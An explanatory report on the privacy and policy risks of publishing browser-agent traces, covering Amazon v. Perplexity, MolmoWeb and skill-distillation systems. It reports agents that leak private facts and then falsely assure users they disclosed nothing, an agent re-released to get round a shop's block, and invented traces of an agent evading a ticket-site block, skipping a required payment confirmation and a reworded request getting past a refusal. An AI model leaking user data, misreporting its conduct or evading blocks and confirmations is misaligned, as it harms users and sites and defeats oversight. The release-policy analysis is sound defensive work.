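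Playwright, a browser-automation tool, can save a logged-in browser's cookies and other stored data to a file. Its *Storage & Authentication* page shows how to log in once, save the file, and load it later to "skip login entirely". Its *Authentication* page warns that the file may contain cookies and headers "that could be used to impersonate you or your test account", and strongly discourages putting it in a repository, even a private one.

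A 2023 intrusion at Okta showed the danger of sharing recorded browser sessions. Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, asked customers with technical problems to upload a HAR file, a recording of browser activity much like a trace. Okta (2023) acknowledged that these files can contain cookies and session tokens. Its security chief, Bradbury (2023), reported in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that an intruder had accessed files from 134 customers and used the tokens to take over sessions at five of them.

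On 17 October, Okta revoked the tokens in the stolen files it had identified. Cloudflare, one of the five customers, wrote that the intruder entered its systems on 18 October with a token from a support ticket. On 19 October, Okta discovered more stolen files, presumably including the one with Cloudflare's token, and revoked their tokens too. A team can revoke only the credentials it knows it has lost, so before publishing its traces, it needs a full inventory of the credentials in them.

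### Where secrets sit in a trace

A reviewer can read a short skill in a few minutes, but a trace may contain dozens of screenshots and repeat the same secret in several forms.

| Part of the trace | What it may reveal |
|---|---|
| Page addresses | user names, order numbers, sign-in tokens |
| Typed text | passwords, card numbers, private messages |
| Screenshots and page code | names, balances, messages from other people |
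| The model's notes | facts from earlier pages, in the model's own words |
| Program output and traffic logs | cookies, API keys |
| Saved login state | everything needed to resume the session |

Private details in an agent's notes are easy to overlook. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had agents read a private fact about a user on one website and then do a task on another. The user had told them not to share personal details with any website. The agents recorded the fact in their notes in 93.3% of sessions when the task on the first website required it, and in 25.5% when it didn't. A team that blacks out a membership number in a screenshot may therefore miss the same number in the agent's notes from a later step.

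Shahriar and colleagues had to replace revealing names in the experiment's page addresses with codes, because an agent could otherwise have learned the secret without opening the page.

### Finding private information in screenshots

In *GUIGuard-Bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find private information in screenshots. They collected 241 traces, containing 4,080 screenshots, from agents on Android phones and Linux computers, and had people mark each private item. Eight models, most of them from 2025, then tried to do the same.

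| Average over eight models | Android | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged whether a screenshot held anything private | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Private items found | 52.9% | 13.5% |
| Items found and labeled correctly throughout | 8.8% | 0.6% |

An item counted as found only if the model gave nearly the right text and drew a box that closely matched the human one. Masking larger areas might work somewhat better, because an oversized box still hides the item, and newer models may also do better. But a cleaning tool that misses even a tenth of the items would leave hundreds in a dataset of this size. Human labels are imperfect too. On a shared set of tasks, ten annotators reached an agreement score of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

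Models are much better at reading private information than at locating it for removal. *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) contains 320 phone traces for 50 invented users, with 2,960 private details planted in them. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, recognized 74.7% of the details in the main comparison and 82.5% in the unmasked condition of a later test. It also inferred about 70% of the facts in the users' profiles, including some that were never explicitly stated on screen. Someone who wants to exploit a published trace only has to read the details and doesn't need to mark where they appear on screen.

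### What masking costs

Cen and colleagues also tried three ways of masking screenshots. The simplest covered private regions. The second split the screen into separate elements, such as a name or an icon, and blurred the private ones. The third did the same but left a private element visible if the agent needed it for the task.

| Masking | Private details recognized by GPT-5-mini | Profile facts inferred by GPT-5-mini | Correct actions by AutoGLM-Phone |
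|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 69.5% | 94.3% |
| Private regions covered directly | 69.1% | 57.9% | 68.4% |
| Private elements blurred | 53.8% | 45.1% | 80.1% |
| Private elements blurred unless needed | 57.1% | 47.2% | 88.4% |

Even the most protective method left more than half of the details readable, which is far too many for a public release. The researchers report up to 58% less profiling for about 8% less task performance, but no single method achieved both. The 58% reduction came from blurring every private element and applies to the weakest model tested. The 8% loss came from the variant that left necessary elements unblurred, and that variant reduced GPT-5-mini's profiling by only 32%.

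Masking also makes it harder for a model to click in the right place. On 970 Android screenshots, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 77.5% when black boxes replaced the original text and to 78.6% when invented text did. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.6% and 72.7%, respectively.

How much this matters depends on what the traces are for. A researcher who wants to count steps or compare costs barely needs the screenshots, but one who wants to rerun a step or train a model on the traces needs the pages to look real. Neither study measured how well a model learns from masked traces.

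Wang and colleagues published only 121 of their 241 real traces. They changed the account holder's name to "Tim Bench", replaced phone numbers with random digits and replaced sensitive chats with generated images. They keep the other 120 traces private, but will test other people's models on them and return only the overall scores. Outsiders can compare models on the private traces but can't check those traces for errors. The team also released 390 synthetic traces, which contain no real person's data but sometimes have distorted text or abrupt changes between screens.

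### Cleaning one trace

Suppose a research team records its agent shopping on a real site for a volunteer named Mara Lind, who wants the cheapest electric guitar under $500. The agent logs in, filters and sorts the listings, and picks a guitar for $450. It then searches Mara's email for discounts and finds that she belongs to a diabetes society. At checkout, it chooses the society from a menu that the shop shows to every customer, and the price drops by 8% to $414.

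The team revokes the credentials before editing the trace, because the company that hosts the model has already received every screenshot. Cen and colleagues note that providers may keep such data for up to 30 days by default.

| Found in the trace | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Saved login file with a session cookie | ends the session and deletes the file |
| Mara's password in the typed text | has her change it and puts a placeholder in the trace |
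| The team's own API key in the debug output | revokes the key and deletes the line |
| Mara's user name in six page addresses | replaces it with the same invented name each time |
| Her name, street and card digits in screenshots | replaces them with invented values |
| A screenshot of her inbox | deletes it and marks the gap |
| A note that Mara belongs to the diabetes society | deletes it |
| Filtering, sorting, listing prices, time and cost per step | keeps them |

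The action record still contains "select option 4", and option 4 on the checkout menu is the diabetes society. A keyword search for Mara's details now finds nothing, and a search for "diabetes" finds only the menu, which looks harmless because every customer sees it.

Such a choice can be strong evidence of a private fact. In experiments by Shahriar and colleagues, agents that knew a user's secret chose the option matching it in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions, although a neutral option would also have completed the task. They chose the same option in only 1.2% of sessions when the user had a different secret. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final message assured the user that it had disclosed nothing, so users cannot rely on that message to detect leaks.

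The invented name protects Mara only while nobody can connect the trace to her. If the team recruited a dozen volunteers from one town, a neighbor who knows about the guitar could make that connection.

Even with the click deleted, the confirmation page still shows $414. If the diabetes society is the only group with an 8% discount, that price reveals the same fact as the click. The team therefore cuts everything after the sorted listings and reports separately that the purchase succeeded. It also has to check any skill the agent learned from the original run, since a checkout routine could have stored option 4 as its default.

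## Amazon v. Perplexity: which traces count as policy-bypassing

Mara Lind let the agent into her shopping account, but the shop may not have wanted it there, and cleaning her trace wouldn't change that. Li and colleagues withhold "policy-bypassing" traces from PANDO's release but don't say whose policies count, so it's unclear from their statement whether a team could publish a trace like hers.

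Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court since November 2025 over a very similar situation. Perplexity's browser agent shopped in Amazon customers' accounts at the customers' request, although Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the agent out.

### Permission from the customer but not from the shop

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. According to Judge Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, when a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

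Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store, and it repeated this after the launch. Perplexity chose not to have Comet signal when its agent was active. That signal would have let Amazon block the agent.

On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that Amazon's conditions of use require agents to identify themselves. According to the letter, Amazon restricted the access of Perplexity's agent in August, and Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours to get around the restriction. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the agent identified itself.

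Kaba also complained that the agent might miss the best price or delivery option and that weaknesses in Comet put customers' data at risk. Perplexity answered that easier shopping brings more sales and happier customers, and that login details stay on the user's computer, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Amazon is developing its own shopping assistants, so the two companies also compete.

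### The injunction and the appeal

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, lacked authorization or went beyond it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the agent out of Amazon's store while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Amazon's losses were well above $5,000, partly because its employees spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)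 reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, put the order on hold before it took effect.

At the hearing in June, the appeals judges asked who had entered Amazon's computers. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity used to enter. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Tung said, according to the investor site Stockopedia.

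On 4 August, the court vacated the injunction, and Smith's opinion for the three judges rejected that analogy on the facts before them. To "access" a computer means to enter it, and the CFAA punishes "whoever" does so without authorization. "Whoever" means a person or a company, and the Assistant is neither, so the judges treated it as a tool and asked who was using it to enter Amazon's computers. Only the browser on the user's computer exchanged data with Amazon. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions, but never contacted Amazon's servers. The judges therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with Perplexity's help, and that Amazon was unlikely to win.

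Courts reached different results in two earlier cases. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for continuing to cause messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The court simply assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers. In 2022, a district court declined to hold BrandTotal liable for a browser extension that copied data Facebook had already sent to its users. Comet's agent does more than passively copy data, so Smith found neither case a perfect match.

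The court resolved any ambiguity in Perplexity's favor because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law. Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary users into criminals for helping Perplexity get in. The claim under the California law failed for the same reason, even though that law defines access more broadly.

The opinion is narrow. The court decided that Perplexity probably didn't access Amazon's computers, so it didn't need to decide whether Amazon's objection made the access unauthorized. The law firm Cooley adds in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* that the result could be different for an agent under tighter company control, or one whose servers contact the website directly.

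### What the ruling means for a research team

The ruling helps the maker of an agent more than the person who runs it. The court said that the user accessed Amazon's computers, and a team that records its own agent on a live shop is in the user's position. In a comment on *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users, which the court left open. If a volunteer's account appears in a published trace, the trace may also be evidence that the volunteer broke the shop's terms, which is another reason to remove anything that identifies the account.

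Goldman also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied ticket-buying software to brokers. As Goldman understands the murky facts, the brokers operated the software but RMG kept helping them. Courts may therefore look at how much a provider does for its users after handing over the software. A team that hosts a demo and runs the agent for strangers does more than one that only publishes code. Its control over the demo may also make it more responsible for what the agent does.

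In a brief filed in the appeal, the Knight Institute and two civil-liberties groups warned that Amazon's interpretation of the hacking laws would discourage journalism and research in the public interest (Knight Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026). The August ruling reduces that risk for people who build research tools, but more of it remains for people who use them.

### The claims that remain

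Amazon's hacking claims are still pending because the appeals court ruled only on the injunction and returned the case to Chesney. Smith also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The law firm Ropes & Gray lists breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property, here servers) as possible claims when an agent breaks a site's terms.

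LinkedIn brought such claims in an earlier dispute with the data company hiQ. hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't violate the CFAA, but the district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another request from Amazon and left its August decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If that accusation concerns how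 Comet communicates with Amazon, it could matter a great deal, because Smith left room for a different result on a different record.

Amazon had also started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on the evening of Sunday 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had agreed to. By Amazon's account, a trace of Muse buying batteries the day before would show a breach of Amazon's terms. If Muse completed the same purchase on Tuesday, the trace would also show Muse getting past a block, even if every recorded click was the same.

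### Five kinds of policy and four traces

A trace can conflict with five kinds of policy:

- the law, including court orders
- a site's terms, which are a contract with its users
- a technical barrier, such as a block or a limit on requests
- a model provider's usage rules, which bind its customers on every site
- the agent's own safeguards, such as a model's trained refusals or a required confirmation before payment.

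Comet mainly raises questions about the law, Amazon's terms and Amazon's August block. The four invented traces below cover a wider range.

An agent buys a lamp through a volunteer's account. The shop's terms ban AI agents, but the shop has never tried to block them.

**Concert.** A ticket site blocks an agent that is collecting prices, and the agent finds a way to continue.

A model refuses to write a fake review on a research team's own test shop, then writes it after the user rewords the request.

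**Train.** An agent buys a train ticket from a railway that welcomes agents, but skips the confirmation that its developers require before any payment.

| Trace | Law | Site's terms | Technical barrier | Provider's rules | Agent's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | probably kept | broken | none | kept | kept |
| Concert | unclear | broken | passed | depends on provider | kept |
| Review | kept | none apply | none | broken | passed |
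| Train | kept | kept | none | kept | passed |

The lamp purchase probably isn't a crime, although the shop could sue for breach of contract. The review trace is lawful only because nobody shops at the test site. On a real shop's site, the same clicks would deceive customers, break the shop's terms and, in many places, break the law.

Counting every broken rule as "policy-bypassing" seems too broad, because the team would have to withhold all four traces. A stranger learns only how to buy a lamp from the lamp trace, and other developers would benefit from seeing how the train agent failed. Counting only clear violations of the law is too narrow, because the team could then publish all four, including a working way past the ticket site's block.

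A better test is whether the trace shows a stranger how to defeat a control that is still in place. The concert and review traces both do, the latter because its rewording might work on the same model elsewhere. The team should withhold the steps in both. It could publish the lamp and train traces after removing private data. The train trace reveals a weakness in the confirmation step, but anyone who wants to avoid that step can already delete it from published code.

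This test also has a weakness, because although the lamp trace defeats no control, an agent trained on thousands of similar traces could learn to shop on any site regardless of its terms. A label giving the site's terms on the recording date would let other teams filter such traces out. The label wouldn't remove the contractual risk, so a team that wants many such traces should ask the shop for permission before recording.

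A reviewer can rarely apply any of these definitions from the trace alone. Screenshots of the lamp purchase don't include the shop's terms or show how the browser identified itself. When the team records a run, it also needs to save the terms, any notices from the site, and every block or refusal.

### From a recording to a skill

Someone writing a report of the concert incident might state only that an agent continued after a block. The trace also contains the steps the agent took, which software can turn into instructions for other agents.

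*Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (Jiang, Peng et al., 2026) describes BrowserBC, which does this with recordings of people using the web. The system removes misclicks and waiting time, then divides the rest into meaningful parts, such as filling in a form. A model turns each part into a written card that explains when to use the procedure, which steps to take, how to recognize success and how to recover from common failures. The system merges cards that describe the same procedure and links related cards in a graph.

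For each new task, BrowserBC retrieves a few relevant cards and adds them to the agent's prompt. The agent still chooses each action from the live page.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Success without cards | Success with cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Hard (self-hosted sites) | 258 | 60.5% | 81.4% |
| ClawBench (live commercial and other sites) | 152 | 32.9% | 68.4% |

On WebArena-Hard, the cards also reduced the average number of tool calls from 31.2 to 22.7. In a smaller test on 30 tasks, a cheaper agent using cards written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 77%, one task fewer than the larger agent's 80%.

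It's unclear how many of the tested cards came from people. Jiang and colleagues present human browsing as the source, but refer to "raw agent trajectories" in their conclusion. The distinction matters little for a release decision, because the system converts human and agent traces into the same kind of card.

The cleaning that makes a card reusable also protects privacy to some extent. BrowserBC discards screen coordinates, login state and personal text, and an audit looks for answers to specific benchmark tasks. Neither step would remove a policy bypass. In the concert trace, the block would look like a failure and the agent's way around it like a recovery, and the cards are supposed to record both.

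A card may also stay useful longer than the original recording. A list of exact clicks can stop working when a site moves a button, but the cards improved results on live sites whose layouts changed between runs. Jiang and colleagues tested ordinary tasks, so their results don't show that instructions for getting past a block would transfer as well. A site can deliberately change its block to stop a bypass, and a model may refuse to follow a harmful card. Still, a team should assume that publishing a bypass trace could also give other people a bypass skill.

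### Why defenders need the traces

A defender could use the same concert trace to produce a card with an instruction to stop when a site blocks the agent, because BrowserBC's cards have fields for things an agent must not do. The ticket site could use the trace to repair its block, and a model provider could add the reworded review request to its safety training. Amazon's employees spent many hours working out how to detect Comet, and detailed traces might have shortened that work.

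Benchmark builders also need traces so that other teams can check their results. If a paper reports only that an agent broke a rule in 40 of 100 runs, another team can't tell whether the agent actually got past a restriction or merely tried to.

The Amazon case shows that a claim is much weaker when others can't reproduce it. Amazon cited several security researchers who had found risks in Comet. Perplexity replied that it had since addressed those risks and that Amazon's own expert couldn't fully replicate them. The Ninth Circuit called Amazon's evidence limited and gave it little weight.

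### Sharing less than the full trace

The safest compromise is to describe the result without the steps. For the concert trace, a team could report the type of site and barrier, the model, the number of attempts and how many succeeded. Readers could then judge how common the problem is, but they would have to trust the team's labels. An outside reviewer could reduce the need for that trust by confirming the count against the full traces.

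Gated access gives the full material to selected people, as Sun and colleagues do with their phone-misuse data. Asking for a stated purpose discourages casual misuse, but an abuser can invent one, and an honest researcher can lose a copy. Gated access works better if the team checks who is asking, sends only the traces that person needs and forbids further sharing. Some questions can be answered without sharing the traces. For example, a misuse benchmark could score other people's models on private traces, as the GUIGuard-Bench team does.

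Benchmark builders can also avoid recording real bypasses. *SafeArena* runs its harmful tasks on stand-in websites, so its traces can show whether a model carries out a harmful request without revealing a way past a real company's defenses. A reworded request that overcomes a model's refusal would still be sensitive, because the model is real.

If a trace reveals a weakness in a live control, the team can notify whoever runs that control before publishing. The concert trace should go to the ticket site and the review trace to the model provider. The team and the recipient can then agree on a publication date, so that the recipient has time to respond but can't suppress the finding forever. Telling the shop about the lamp trace would do little good, since the shop has no flaw to fix and might close the volunteer's account.

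A repair doesn't always make the full trace safe to publish. Operators of other ticket sites may use the same kind of block without knowing about the problem. The repair may also stop only the exact sequence in the recording, while a card made from that recording describes a more general procedure. Before releasing the steps, the team should ask the site's operator to test variations, and keep the steps private if any of them still work.

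## MolmoWeb: an open release with safeguards outside the model

In spring 2026, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released MolmoWeb, a browser agent that anyone can download, run and retrain, along with nearly everything that went into it. Ai2 restrained the agent by leaving tasks with logins and payments out of its training and by adding safety checks to a public demo.

### What Ai2 released

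Ai2 released the MolmoWeb agent on 24 March in two sizes, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, also called its weights). The model sees web pages only as screenshots, and people can run it on their own computers (Ai2, *MolmoWeb*, 2026).

The training data came out with the weights. Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoWeb*, list 278,500 traces from about 2,600 websites.

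| Source of the traces | Number |
|---|---|
| Single agents that read an outline of the page | 70,000 |
| Several agents that plan, act and check together | 35,000 |
| Agents practicing one skill, such as filling in a form | 5,500 |
| Automatic walks along a website's links | 16,000 |
| People doing whole tasks | 36,000 |
| Single skills cut from the human recordings | 116,000 |

The last row consists of pieces of the human recordings, so it isn't new data. Crowdworkers made the recordings on about 1,100 websites, using a Chrome extension that saved their clicks, typing and screenshots.

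On 10 April, Ai2 added the training code, the recording tool, the software that generates synthetic traces, a program for testing agents, and the code for the demo's user interface.

### A score that other agents soon passed

The 8B model completed 78.2% of tasks on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses 15 popular live websites, and 35.3% on Online-Mind2Web, which covers 136 websites. Ai2 described its models as the best open-weight web agents. However, *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists Holo2, an open 8B model from 2025, at 80.2% on WebVoyager.

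Stronger agents followed within months. The table includes two sizes of Microsoft's Fara1.5, the GPT-5.4 agent that produced its training traces, and the 8B model from *RMSWeb* (2026).

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoWeb-8B | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| RMSWeb (8B) | 86.4% | 66.4% |
| Fara1.5-9B | 86.6% | 63.4% |
| Fara1.5-27B | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.4 agent | 93.4% | 83.4% |

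In *OpenWebRL* (2026), a model half the size of MolmoWeb-8B beat it by 31.7 points on Online-Mind2Web. On WebVoyager, the 27B model in *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) scored 2.8 points higher than an agent built on GPT-5.

WebVoyager scores are probably too high in general, because a language model decides whether each run succeeded. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes an outside check of Microsoft's earlier browser agent in which human judges put its success rate at 62%, compared with 73.5% from the automatic judge.

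The scores also depend on how the agent reaches the web. Both Ai2 and Microsoft ran their tests through Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for agents. Microsoft had found that websites block these browsers less often. When Microsoft collected traces of single-item shopping tasks, using Browserbase raised the share of verified successes from 9% to 35%. MolmoWeb would probably fail more often without such a service, so a website's own defenses still work against an agent that its developer no longer controls.

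### What the demo blocks

If a user asks Ai2's hosted demo to log in to a shop and buy a guitar, software around the model applies several checks. The demo rejects the request if a Google text-analysis service flags it as unsafe. It visits the shop only if the shop is on Ai2's list of allowed websites. Before the agent types anything, the software checks the field type and blocks any action on password and card fields.

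These checks are in the software that carries out the model's actions, not in the weights. People who download MolmoWeb run that software themselves, so they have no safeguards to defeat. The Decoder pointed this out in *AI2's fully open web agent MolmoWeb navigates the web using only screenshots*, and Ai2 says so in its announcement.

Ai2's model card, *MolmoWeb-8B*, describes the model as intended for research and education under Ai2's responsible-use guidelines. But Ai2 released the model under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows any use, including commercial use, so the license doesn't replace the missing checks.

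The demo's rules still prevent some misuse. A casual abuser who can't set up a model themselves can't use the demo to spam a forum that isn't on the list of allowed sites, and Ai2 can remove sites from the list the day it notices a problem.

### Whether the login exclusion lasts

Ai2 says it left out logins and financial transactions because of safety and privacy concerns. It began excluding them when choosing tasks. Language models wrote many of the crowdworkers' tasks, and Ai2 told the models not to propose any that required a login or personal information such as a name, address or card number.

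The exclusion still leaves closely related tasks in the training data. The synthetic task categories include "transactional" (such as buying and booking) and "messaging" (such as posting content). The agents may have stopped before any payment, but the human recordings also cover submitting forms and adding items to a cart. A login page is a short form with a button, so MolmoWeb's training covers the actions needed to log in, even if it included few login pages.

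A user can also bypass the login step by logging in by hand before starting the agent. The agent would still face unfamiliar pages, such as an inbox or an order history. Microsoft's experiments in *Fara1.5* give some idea of how much that matters. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues built six imitation websites for email, calendars and other services that normally require an account. Fara-7B, trained only on the public web, completed 18.8% of the tasks there. Fara1.5-9B, which had trained on those six sites, completed 71.8% of new tasks on them.

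This comparison exaggerates the effect of the missing data. Fara1.5-9B started from a newer base model, and Microsoft had trained Fara-7B to stop before steps such as sending an email, so some of Fara-7B's failures may have been stops it was trained to make. Even so, the results suggest that an agent trained without login tasks performs worse on tasks that require a login, and that more training can largely fix this.

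The extra training doesn't require real accounts. In another experiment, the Fara1.5 team trained a model on imitations of four public websites. Its success rate on the real sites was 83.4%, compared with 73.4% for a model trained on a little data from other sites.

Nobody has measured how many login traces MolmoWeb would need, but Ai2's experiments suggest thousands rather than hundreds of thousands. Training on 2,700 synthetic traces gave 53.0% on WebVoyager. In a separate test, training on a tenth of an earlier version of the dataset gave 63.2%, compared with 68.5% for all of it.

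Recording a few thousand tasks is affordable. For *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) spent about $32,000 on a dataset of 22,625 desktop tasks, including written reasoning for each step. At that rate, 2,700 recordings would cost about $3,800, plus computing for training. MolmoWeb's users already have the tools, since Ai2 presents its recorder as a way to "record human task demonstrations, then fine-tune the model on that data" (fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples).

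The exclusion therefore does little to limit what other people can do with MolmoWeb, but it gives lasting protection to the people in the dataset. Crowdworkers who don't log in for a task leave fewer messages, account pages and card numbers in the recordings, and later changes to the model don't affect what was recorded.

Ai2 could have protected them further by keeping the human recordings private, with little effect on the agent's performance. In the same earlier version of the dataset, adding 28,000 human traces to 106,000 synthetic ones raised the WebVoyager score from 67.8% to 68.5% and lowered the Online-Mind2Web score from 22.0% to 21.4%. Withholding the recordings would mainly have hurt researchers who study how people use the web.

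### Restraint inside the weights

Microsoft used training data to teach Fara-7B, released in November 2025, to refuse harmful tasks itself and to stop at what Microsoft calls critical points, such as paying, sending an email or entering personal details. According to Microsoft Research's announcement, *Fara-7B*, the model refused 82% of 111 harmful requests. Microsoft Research's model card, also titled *Fara-7B* (2025), includes spam and large-scale scraping among the tasks the model should refuse.

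These habits remain after a download, unlike the checks in Ai2's demo. The result also suggests that small open models don't have to accept everything the way two of them did in the phone study, although the studies used different tasks. MolmoWeb received no comparable training. The parts of its training mix add up to 100%, and none consists of refusals.

Critical points, such as a stop before payment, protect the user from the agent's mistakes. They do little for a forum when the user is a spammer who approves every post, so only refusals protect the forum. Fara1.5 will also submit a form without asking again if the original request supplies the details and gives permission.

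Users can undo both with further training. Microsoft itself changed how its agents behave at critical points. To let them finish useful tasks, it trained Fara1.5 to complete irreversible steps once the user approves. Someone else could train a copy to skip the approval. Whether Fara-7B stops at critical points also depends partly on the prompt. In the model card, Microsoft tells users to always begin with an instruction to stop at these points, but a user can delete it.

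Removing built-in refusals takes some retraining, so they deter more people than the demo's checks do. But a determined abuser could find the effort worthwhile, since efficient agents are cheap to run. Fara-7B cost 2.5 cents per WebVoyager task at market hosting prices, or about 3.4 cents per success. PANDO's figure was 14.6 cents, though on a different benchmark.

### Openness and recall

Ai2 argues that publishing everything makes web agents safer in the long run. The most capable agents come from companies that keep their data and methods secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to understand how the agents work. Ai2 lists several unsolved problems, including how agents should respect websites' terms and how to prevent irreversible actions, and says an open system lets more people work on them.

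MolmoWeb's release lets anyone search its traces for password fields or read the instructions that produced its tasks. Outsiders can tell from these that the login exclusion doesn't cover all buying and messaging. Nobody outside Microsoft can inspect Fara-7B's training traces in the same way.

MolmoWeb's weights, like a latent skill, aren't human-readable. The model does write a thought before each action, which Ai2 says lets users follow its reasoning and intervene. But Gupta and colleagues found that the thought and the action sometimes don't match.

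Broader safety work may take longer to appear than better agents. *OpenWebRL*, *RMSWeb* and *Fara-1.5* all appeared within five months of the release and compare their scores with MolmoWeb's, but they are mainly about completing more tasks.

The objection to Ai2's approach is that nobody can recall published weights. Ai2 relied on users to download two routine corrections. On 29 March, it fixed a version of the 8B model and recommended that anyone with an older copy download it again, and in April it made the same request about the training data. People who want accurate results have a reason to comply, but an abuser who prefers the old version can keep it. Likewise, if a trace contained a crowdworker's home address, Ai2 could not remove it from copies already downloaded. The number of copies can be large, and Hugging Face showed 1,646 downloads of MolmoWeb-8B in one month and 81,458 of Fara-7B.

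The harm from an irreversible release depends on what else is available. If Ai2 had withheld MolmoWeb's weights in March, an abuser could have used Fara-7B or Holo2, and since July the stronger Fara1.5 has been available under a permissive license. This is a good argument for releasing MolmoWeb's weights, but it wouldn't justify releasing an agent well ahead of every open one. It also doesn't apply to private data, because the address in that trace might not be public anywhere else.

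### Four releases compared

OpenCUA, the project behind the $32,000 dataset, faced a harder privacy problem than MolmoWeb. People recorded tasks on their own computers, in applications that included WhatsApp and Gmail, so the team couldn't rely on avoiding accounts to protect their privacy.

Each person signed a consent form that explained what the tool records and prohibited recording private information. The recordings stayed on the person's computer until he or she chose to upload them, and each person could first review the video and every recorded action. A team member then checked each task by hand, and GPT-4o rated its privacy risk from "none" to "high". The team rejected tasks that contained private information.

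The automatic check sometimes gave a high rating to a recording that showed an empty password field. It worked mainly from written descriptions of each step, so it could also miss details that appear only in screenshots. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that informed consent makes the dataset less representative, because people who worry about the risks decline to take part.

Microsoft said it released Fara-7B openly to "lower the barrier to experimenting with" computer-use agents. PANDO uses almost the same phrase to warn about a lower barrier to unwanted automation.

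| Project | Released | Withheld or left out | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANDO | benchmark code, prompts, anonymized traces | credentials, private site state, policy-bypassing traces | cheaper agents also make unwanted automation easier |
| MolmoWeb | weights, training data, training code, recorder, demo interface code | tasks with logins or payments | exclusion for safety and privacy; openness so that more people can study agents and make them safer |
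| OpenCUA | weights, 22,625 human traces, code, recorder, benchmark | recordings with private information; about 18,800 traces made by the company Moonshot AI | privacy of the people recorded; openness so that researchers can study abilities and risks |
| Fara-7B | weights, code to run the model, benchmark of 609 tasks | 145,000 training traces | openness to encourage experiments and improvements |

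The teams can still change some of these choices:

| Choice | Can the team reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Rules of a hosted demo | yes, immediately |
| Withholding traces or weights | yes, by publishing them later |
| Leaving login tasks out of training | yes, in its next model; users can already do so in their own copies |
| Training a model to refuse | yes, in its next model; users can already do so in their own copies |
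| Publishing weights, code or traces | no, it can only correct or remove its own copy |

It makes sense to release in stages because a team can't undo a release. Ai2 could have opened the demo first, watched what people tried to do with it, and released the weights a few months later. That would have delayed honest researchers, and Ai2 would have learned little about misuse elsewhere from a demo limited to a short list of sites. Delay has a clearer benefit for human recordings, because people who change their minds can still withdraw a trace that nobody outside the team has downloaded.

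## SkillWeaver: skills that make weaker agents more capable

PANDO's developers present their readable skill library as a safeguard, but it also contains working procedures that other agents can use without learning them first. If those procedures make a weak agent much more capable, a team may need to withhold the library even though it is human-readable.

### How SkillWeaver builds a library

*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns a website before any user gives it a task. GPT-4o looks at a page and suggests shortcuts that the site's users might want. It rates each one for usefulness and the number of clicks it would replace, then picks the one with the highest total. An agent attempts the task, and a separate model call judges from the action log and screenshots whether it succeeded.

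After the model succeeds at a task, it rewrites the run as a Python function that operates the browser. Software checks the code for common mistakes, and the system runs the function, making up test values if the function needs them. Notes inside the function record how earlier uses went. The system runs 160 rounds on each site. Each round either tries a new skill or tests an old one, and later functions can call earlier ones.

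One function identifies a pill on Drugs.com from its color, shape and imprint. It also clicks "Agree and Continue" on the site's terms, so a user who relies on the function may never see them.

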